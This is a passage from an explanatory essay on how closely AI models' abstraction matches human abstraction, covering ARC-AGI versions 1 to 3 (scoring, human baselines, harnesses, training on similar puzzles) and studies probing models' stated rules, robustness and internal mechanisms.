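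The most serious practical difficulty is that models learn each type of test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had raised the score.

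A higher score on a familiar type of puzzle could mean that a model learns better or that it has had more practice. Chollet's formula would separate the two, but it needs a measure of the model's experience, and companies rarely publish what they train on. Changing the format, as ARC Prize did in 2026 when it moved from grids to games, removes much of the benefit of practice. Models' scores soon after such a change are better evidence of how well they learn than their later scores.

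## What the ARC-AGI scores from 2019 to 2026 show

The three versions of ARC-AGI test the size claim fairly directly, because they assume very little knowledge and people can solve them without training. AI scores have risen sharply on all three. But the same percentage means different things on different versions, and the quoted human scores need to be interpreted as carefully as the AI scores.

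### Version 1

The first contest on Chollet's puzzles, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The winning program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Most entrants used some version of this approach for the next three years.

People did much better, though by how much depends on who was tested. Chollet and colleagues report that the usual human figures, 97% and 98%, come from just two people. Solim LeGris and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people online in 2024 and found an average score of about 64% on Chollet's public evaluation puzzles.

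Neural networks overtook the handwritten operations in the 2024 contest, where the top score was 53.5%. The best systems used test-time training. They made extra examples from each new puzzle, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and adjusted the network on those examples before answering. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The higher score cost about $4,500 a puzzle, while people take about 30 seconds a puzzle on average. A year later GPT-5.2 scored in the same range for about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made far fewer parallel attempts.

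Scores in this range no longer require a general-purpose model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network trained only on ARC data. Its designers built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. A high score on version 1 is therefore weak evidence of general abstraction. The network solved only about 17% of version 2.

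### Version 2

ARC Prize released version 2 in March 2025. The puzzles look like those in version 1 but need more steps of reasoning, and some require the solver to treat a shape as a symbol for something else. People take about five minutes on average. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept the ones that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and that public reasoning systems scored in the single digits. OpenAI's public release of o3 scored about 3%, far below the preview's results on version 1, although people still found the new puzzles manageable. The winner of that year's contest reached 24%, at about 20 cents a puzzle.

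*OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 was above 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle. The contest entrants caught up by the end of the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% grand prize threshold, which nobody had reached in the two previous contests. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

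ARC Prize thinks practice accounts for some of the commercial models' gains, whether or not the companies intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers with software, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After the model has practiced on millions of these puzzles, a hidden test puzzle will probably resemble one it has already solved, so it needs less of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

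Practice on the format can't be the whole explanation, though, because o3 had trained on version 1 puzzles and still did very badly on version 2. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise from 3% to 90% came from better reasoning rather than more practice. ARC Prize responded by changing the format.

### Version 3: games without instructions

Version 3, released on March 25, 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

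The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

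The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Each level's score is the ratio of human moves to AI moves, squared. If the human standard for a level is 10 moves, it works like this:

```
AI moves      10      13      20      50      100
score       100%     59%     25%      4%       1%
```

Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. The score counts only moves that affect the game, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower it. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so the player with 100 moves would score zero in an official test.

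Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. Someone who finishes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

These rules make weak players look even weaker, so a score below 1% doesn't mean that a model understood nothing. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many moves as people did, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7%.

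### Which humans?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that at least two people finished each game. About ten members of the public tried each game, with one attempt per person, in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco.

Individual players often failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across the 25 games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. So 100% is what a small group of people can do between them, and a typical person playing all 135 games would score far less.

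ARC Prize also changed the human standard soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard on each level was originally the second-best of ten players, with scores capped at 100% per level. By April 20, the standard was the median player among those who had completed the level, and the cap was 115%. ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from matching the second-best player's total, however well they played afterwards. Under the 100% cap, a player who easily beat the standard on every level but fell short on one would also score below 100% overall.

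ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point. On a single level it can be much larger, if a player is close to the human range:

```
second-best player: 20 moves     median player: 30 moves     AI: 25 moves

old rule:   (20/25)²  =  64%
new rule:   (30/25)²  =  144%, capped at 115%
```

A model that beats the human baseline on version 3 has beaten the middle of the group that completed the level. It may still be slower than the best players, but it has done better than everyone who gave up.

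### From under 1% to 99.9%

A model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that sends the model each screen, passes its moves to the game, and determines what tools and memory it has. ARC Prize tests every model with the same minimal harness, and since September it has also published results with each provider's own memory settings.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
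|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

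The December rows show when ARC Prize released its results for the year, which Faisal reports. The first row uses the new human standard. Under the original standard, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, behind two other models, but differences this small mean little.

The squared formula makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. If Sol and Astra had both completed every level, a score of 7.8% would mean using about 3.6 times as many moves as people, and 62.7% about 1.3 times as many. Both models probably left some levels unfinished, which also lowered their scores, but an eightfold rise in the score could still come from a much smaller change in how well a model plays.

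Smaller systems have improved too. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the team Tufa Labs won with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and the system tried those actions so that it might reach a win by chance. In December 2026, Tufa Labs won the full contest with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. A $700,000 grand prize for version 3 remains unclaimed.

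### Three ways to misunderstand a game

In the spring, while scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize studied why in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 game runs. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way round and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the bucket by its fourth move, and had seen another key dip the bucket in paint by its sixth. It never worked out that it had to use both to reproduce the picture, and it scored zero.

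The models also used abstractions from their training data at the wrong level. They repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning, which includes "bricks at the top and a paddle" and a guess that the object in the middle was the ball. The model then wasted moves testing rules that the game didn't have.

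In Gentner's terms, GPT-5.5 had matched the objects' attributes and acted as if the relations between them matched too. Breakout could have helped if the model had kept only a general idea from it, such as "one object may be under my control", and dropped the paddle and the ball. This is good evidence for the sceptics' description of what AI lacked, at least for models from the spring of 2026.

Finally, the models sometimes won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the next level, where the player had to push shapes into matching outlines, the model kept a version of the same theory and never recovered.

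The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a simple theory and acted on it with confidence, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In a game based on reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This comparison is a little uncertain because GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the official test. ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that prompted it to explain its reasoning, which may have changed how it played.

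### Astra's notes

Four or five months later, GPT-6 Astra showed little sign of these problems. ARC Prize published some of the notes it wrote to itself while playing. In a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. In another game, it recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and noted that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

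These notes leave out almost all of the screen's 4,096 cells and keep only what affects the next few moves, in a form the model can reuse on later screens. That is abstraction in the ordinary sense, at least within one game. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes but thought Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

With a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 lacked a check like that when it wrongly inferred that it was teleporting.

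With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Instead, the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

The comparison isn't quite even. People had only about 20 minutes per game and received $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer moves. Under those conditions, pressing a key to see what happens is a sensible way to learn. A model that can reason at length before every move has less need to experiment.

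Action efficiency also counts only the experience a player gets inside the game, not the earlier training that Chollet's definition of intelligence would include. Astra's results show that a system can learn a new game in very few moves after an enormous amount of training, but not that its training was efficient.

### What the harness contributes

The same Astra model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's standard harness carries over only what the model writes in its visible reply, so any private reasoning is lost after each move. OpenAI's settings keep that reasoning, and when a session gets too long for the model to process at once, they summarise the older parts instead of cutting them off.

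The argument over these settings began in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI tested Sol with its own memory settings and got 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official test. In response, Chollet ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost.

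Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics of the September result complained that it relied on proprietary software that rival developers couldn't use. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the software uses documented features that any developer can call. Both are partly right, since anyone can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models.

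TNW also points out that, in ARC Prize's data, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory settings and its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Keeping track of the session seems to have mattered much more than thinking hard before each move.

The higher score is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because human players had no scratch pad but could remember their train of thought from one key press to the next. ARC Prize partly disagrees, because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in that harness, which suggests that models are getting better at this.

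Models have to be compared on the same harness. Many reports, including TNW's at first, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the type of harness that gave Sol 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%. The improvement is very large in both comparisons, and the harness can't explain it, because both models in each comparison used roughly the same type of harness.

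A harness built for particular games is different, because its builders can put their own abstractions into it. Researchers at Duke University developed one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The game where the harness made no difference is an awkward example, however, because it is the one that only two of 14 people finished.

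More general harnesses have done well too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three from July 2026 with self-reported scores of 99% to 100% on the public games, at costs between $400 and $2,986. All three made the model test its theory of the game, for instance by checking whether its rules would reproduce the moves and screens so far. This testing is a remedy for the failures that ARC Prize had found in the spring, but in July it came from the people who built the harnesses. By September, Astra was building its own models of the games without a special harness. ARC Prize had expected this, because step-by-step reasoning also began as a technique that outside researchers used with GPT-3 before OpenAI trained models to do it.

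### Practice and price

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. It had time to, because Astra came out more than five months after version 3 launched, and anyone could play the 25 public games. Five leading AI companies are also among the sponsors of version 3, though ARC Prize has appointed an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

Practice would have helped less with the games than it did with the grid puzzles, because the private games have mostly different mechanics and a player still has to discover what each key does. But a model could learn general habits from practice, such as trying every key once and writing down the result, that might help only with games of this type.

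Astra's results on other tests give mixed evidence about whether its ability to abstract improved as much as its ARC score. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model at some tasks, including banking support and scientific programming. If its ability to abstract had improved that much, one would expect some of the gain to appear there. But Epoch AI's index put Astra ahead of every earlier model.

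Cost is a simpler question. ARC Prize's testers received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus the bonuses. If they finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, the costs compare roughly as follows:

```
Astra:            $18,817 / 55 games        ≈  $342 a game
human attempt:    $115 / 9 games            ≈  $13
human success:    $12.78 / 0.42  +  $5      ≈  $35
```

So Astra cost about ten times as much as a person for each game solved. The true ratio is probably lower, because people would have finished fewer of the harder private games that Astra played. ARC Prize also estimated the energy that a player's brain uses in a session, which would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. Using that figure overstates how much cheaper people are, because it compares the energy cost of a brain with the retail price of a commercial service.

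A tenfold difference in cost matters for Chollet's idea of efficiency, but it is weak evidence about whether a system can abstract. The difference also may not last, since the cost per puzzle in version 1 fell by a factor of several hundred within a year, and Astra's 99.9% run cost less than any of its runs in the standard harness.

### The size claim after Astra

When Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no AI system was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction, the best ARC score was about 20%, from a program that relied on handwritten operations. A general-purpose model can now learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from a few core ideas at least as well as the median successful human player, on hidden games that people designed to be hard for AI. For this kind of learning, the claim that the gap between AI and humans is large has become very hard to defend.

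Sceptics who have looked at the result mostly accept that much. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it a genuine advance and felt vindicated that OpenAI's model was building the kind of symbolic models he had long recommended. He said the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC's games can't settle this, because they always behave the same way, every level has a definite goal, and almost everything on the screen is there for a reason. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to decide which of many details matter and may never find out whether the decision was right.

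AI has also reached high scores faster on each successive version. It took five years to pass 85% on version 1, about 16 months at most to pass 90% on version 2, and less than six months to reach 99.9% on version 3. This could mean that AI is quickly getting better at abstraction in general, that companies are getting better at mastering whatever ARC Prize releases, or both. But scores on each new version have started close to zero, and these low starting scores are harder to explain if the models of early 2026 already had a general ability to abstract.

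ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of old ones. That would differ from the first three versions, which relied on tasks that untrained people find easy. Most people seldom invent anything, so unless ARC Prize finds forms of invention that ordinary people can manage in a short session, a low AI score on version 4 would no longer show a gap between AI and a typical person.

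## Whether models use the same abstractions as people

ARC scores measure performance, while the size claim is about competence, the general ability behind the scores. To study competence, researchers have asked models to state the rules they used, changed problems in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands them, and examined the networks' internal workings.

### Right answers from unintended rules

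Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, compared models' rules with people's on ConceptARC, the set of simple puzzles grouped by concept. For each of its 480 test grids, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to give the output grid and a rule in plain English. The models received the grids as digits in some runs and as images in others, and in some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human answers and rules came from an earlier study, in which people saw the grids as images.

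| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

o3 did slightly better than people on text. Claude scored 60.2%, but would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

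The researchers then classified each rule as "intended" if it captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the examples using another pattern, or "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples. One researcher classified each rule and a second checked it. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

One of the puzzles was the one about removing the top and bottom objects, where Gemini sorted the shapes by size and colour number instead. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave much the same rule, while o3's was to delete every object of the smallest size. A made-up version of the puzzle shows how these rules come apart:

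```
                  EXAMPLE                    TEST
                  size   colour number       size   colour number
top shape          4          1               7          4
second shape       4          8               5          6
third shape        9          2               5          2
bottom shape       4          3               8          1

REMOVES
human rule        top, bottom                top, bottom
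Gemini's rule     top, bottom                second, third
o3's rule         top, second, bottom        second, third
```

Gemini's rule gives the right answer on the example only because of the colour numbers, and it removes the wrong shapes on the test. The rule from o3 fails even on the example.

An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver must output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by number and choose the second smallest, which happened to be the one in the middle.

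About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Many of the models' unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours. Others depended only on neighbouring cells. To find the lowest shape in a stack of overlapping ones, for example, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. Models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

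The human figure is less certain than the others because 19% of the rules that came with people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the classifiable rules were intended, but the true gap could be smaller than reported. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers.

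People and models also received different material in the comparison. People given the grids as digits might also have noticed that 8 is bigger than 3, but Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested this. The models date from 2025, and the team didn't use the highest reasoning settings.

In more than 90% of the cases the team examined, the output grid followed the rule the model stated, though the model might not have used that rule. But when the team gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the grids. Across its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 grids. It therefore seems able to find most of the concepts, but it doesn't reliably choose them over other patterns that fit.

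With images, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. When it could use Python, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the grids but produced the right output for only 29%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and produced the right output for 5.8%. The models often got the size of a grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place, so their low scores partly reflect poor visual perception.

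The team also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits by replacing each one in the ARC-AGI puzzles with a symbol such as "&" or "@", which doesn't change the puzzle. The average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on version 1 and from 23% to 15% on version 2. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the usual format through training on ARC puzzles. Symbols may also be harder to read as a grid, for people as well as models, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much GPT-5.2 relied on numerical shortcuts.

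### Getting every test right

A rule that works by luck is less likely to pass many tests than one or two. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten tests. Their software builds each puzzle from a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might draw a yellow rectangle with red dots inside and outside it, select the dots inside, and turn them green. The team reviewed every puzzle by hand, and a separate annotator, who saw only the puzzles, named the intended concept for 97% of them.

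The models tested were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the tests right. It solved at least one of the ten tests in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If Qwen's successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten tests in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01), so it probably had the right rule for a fair number of them. But a solver that has the right rule and applies it carefully should solve all ten, and on most puzzles Qwen solved some and failed others. Some of those failures were probably copying errors, since Beger and colleagues had found that models struggle to reproduce large grids. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, where most of the grid stays the same, people scored 89% and o3 scored 47%. People make copying errors too, and without human scores on the new puzzles we can't easily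 tell how far below the human level 23% is.

Qwen did best on puzzles about position, scoring 83% on finding the centre. It did much worse on comparing objects, scoring 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. "Same and different" is a basic relation between objects, so this weakness fits the sceptics' view that models handle features better than relations.

A much smaller network, with 18 million parameters, beat all the language models after training on more examples of each puzzle. It solved all ten tests in only 2% of puzzles when trained on three examples of each, but in 58% when trained on 24. This illustrates Chollet's point that a system can make up for weak abstraction with more examples of the same task.

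### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can do more with it than apply it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses of the rules behind ARC puzzles. A model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

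They gave these tasks to five models that predate GPT-6 Astra, using the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The three commercial models produced the right output grid on 84% to 89% of puzzles in the ordinary test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all five new tests on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 38%. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

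Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. A model that passed each test 89% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 56% of the time. To separate this effect from real gaps in understanding, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when they tested five different uses once each, and in 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. The different uses exposed some extra failures, but most failures would have appeared with simple repetition. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both.

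The team also found that models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule elsewhere. In those cases, the program agreed with the model's wrong answer only 21% of the time. That figure was almost certain to be low, because a correct program will rarely agree with a wrong answer. The existence of such cases matters more, since a person who could write out the rule exactly could probably recognise an example of it. But the comparison didn't include people, and the researchers mostly used low reasoning settings. Some of the pairs they counted as wrong might also follow another rule that fits the original examples.

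The name PotARCin refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term that Marina Mancoridis and colleagues coined in 2025 after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in familiar ways, so teachers can write questions that catch the usual mistakes. A model that misunderstands things in unusual ways could pass the same exam.

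People seem to share their mistakes. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave up to 75 ARC puzzles each to 260 people, who solved 80% to 90% of them within three attempts. Their wrong answers often matched, and in some cases at least five people drew exactly the same wrong grid. Having humanlike abstractions therefore means tending to make the same mistakes as people, as well as getting the same things right.

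### The letter-string dispute

Researchers had already had much the same argument about Hofstadter's letter-string analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved them about as well as people. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave people and GPT-3 modified versions, including some that skipped letters. GPT-3 did worse on these, but people did not.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went further by shuffling the alphabet or replacing it with symbols. A made-up problem of this type looks like this:

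```
The alphabet is:  g k a t m f ...

one step:    g k a  ->  g k t       k a t  ->  ?      answer: k a m
two steps:   g k a  ->  g k m       k a t  ->  ?      answer: k a f
```

The analogy is the same as in the normal alphabet, but a solver can't rely on having seen "abc" thousands of times. The models did worse with the new alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell also asked them simple questions, such as which letter comes after a given one, to check that they could read the new alphabets.

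Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the difficulty was counting. Finding the letter two places on in a shuffled alphabet requires keeping track of positions, which language models were bad at. When the researchers let GPT-4 count by running code, it solved the shuffled-alphabet problems about as well as people.

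Both sides distinguished performance from competence but drew opposite conclusions. Lewis and Mitchell thought the original success overstated GPT-3's ability, while Webb and his co-authors thought the later failures understated GPT-4's. The result with code supports the second view, at least for GPT-4, because running code can help with counting but doesn't supply the analogy. It doesn't explain everything people find easy, since they can solve these problems by looking along a printed alphabet. These models are long out of date, but anyone who finds a failure in a newer one still has to check whether the cause is poor abstraction or the lack of some other skill the test needs.

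### Looking inside the models

Stated rules and test scores are indirect evidence of which abstractions a model uses. Researchers can also examine what a network computes while producing an answer, and change that computation to see how the answer is affected.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama3-70B, an open model. The task was to complete patterns made of arbitrary tokens:

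```
ABA rule:   ga ti ga      no lu no      ve ki __   ->   ve
ABB rule:   ga ti ti      no lu lu      ve ki __   ->   ki
```

The tokens are random, so associations between particular words don't help. Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Llama got 95% right after two examples. Yang and colleagues traced its method to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information from one position in the text to another:

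1. Heads in the early layers label each item by its role. The third item in "ga ti ga" counts as an A because it matches the first.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict the next role. Under the ABA rule, it is an A.
3. Heads in the later layers look up which item has that role in the unfinished pattern, and the model produces "ve".

To test whether these heads caused the answers, the researchers copied their activity from a run with one rule into a run with the other. The model's preference shifted towards the answer that fitted the copied rule. When they switched the heads off, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

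This is the best direct evidence that a language model can compute with something like variables, which Marcus has long said abstraction requires. It supports his view that symbols are needed but counts against the view that someone has to build them in. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads also retain some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

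In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when networks learn such variables and when they learn a shortcut instead. They trained small networks on similar patterns, but in some versions each token always had the same role. A network could then learn "this token is always an A" without learning the rule. Li and Webb tested which one a network had learned by swapping the tokens' roles after training.

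Networks trained this way with only 100 tokens and two rules did almost perfectly on ordinary tests but failed after the swap. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed both tests. Variety also helped when the tokens had no fixed roles. Replacing a network's internal code for one rule with its code for another changed the answer as expected only 5% of the time with 100 tokens and two rules, but 95% of the time with ten rules. Even a simple network with no attention heads learned the abstract solution when its training was varied enough.

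This is experimental support for the optimists' argument that varied text favors general concepts over tricks. Both kinds of network scored high on familiar material, so such scores can't show whether a model has learned concepts or tricks. But the tasks were tiny, and the networks reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama.

Larger models seem to form some general categories too, though not always the ones that people would name. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read the examples for each of their puzzles. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature had more similar activity than two that didn't. In the layer where this grouping was clearest, the figure was 73% for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", compared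 with 50% by chance. Similar-looking grids explained little of the grouping by action. The team hasn't shown that the model uses these groupings when it answers, and nobody has checked whether people would group the same puzzles by concept or by action.

Models that handle several languages also show signs of abstraction. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on neurons that are active in more than one language. These neurons make up a growing share in newer generations of models, and switching them off does disproportionately more damage than switching off single-language neurons. This suggests that models increasingly do some of their reasoning in a form that doesn't depend on the language of the question.

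#### Robins, penguins and orbits

Other studies of the networks found less resemblance to people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with the results of classic psychology experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. It grouped the models' internal codes for the words and found that the groups matched human categories such as birds and furniture well above chance.

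The models did worse at capturing how typical each item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most models, the similarity between the internal codes for an item and its category had a correlation below 0.2, out of a possible 1, with people's ratings. But this measures how close two words are in the network, and a model might still rank robins above penguins if asked. The researchers couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they needed access to the internal codes.

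Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. But their measure gives better scores to groups that are compact in the model's internal representations, and they formed the models' groups with a method designed to find compact groups. That gave the models an advantage over human categories, so this result is weaker evidence than the typicality ratings.

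Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a case in which the right abstraction is known. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from their geometry, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and the tides. The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to see whether it would learn Newton's law.

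The network predicted orbits almost perfectly, including in solar systems it had never seen. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance:

```
Newton:              force  ∝  m₁ × m₂ / r²
network, sample 2:   force  ∝  cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
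network, sample 5:   force  ∝  cos(cos(e^m₂))
```

They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got a different nonsensical formula each time. The two shown here ignore distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the principle behind the data. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned little beyond what their training task required.

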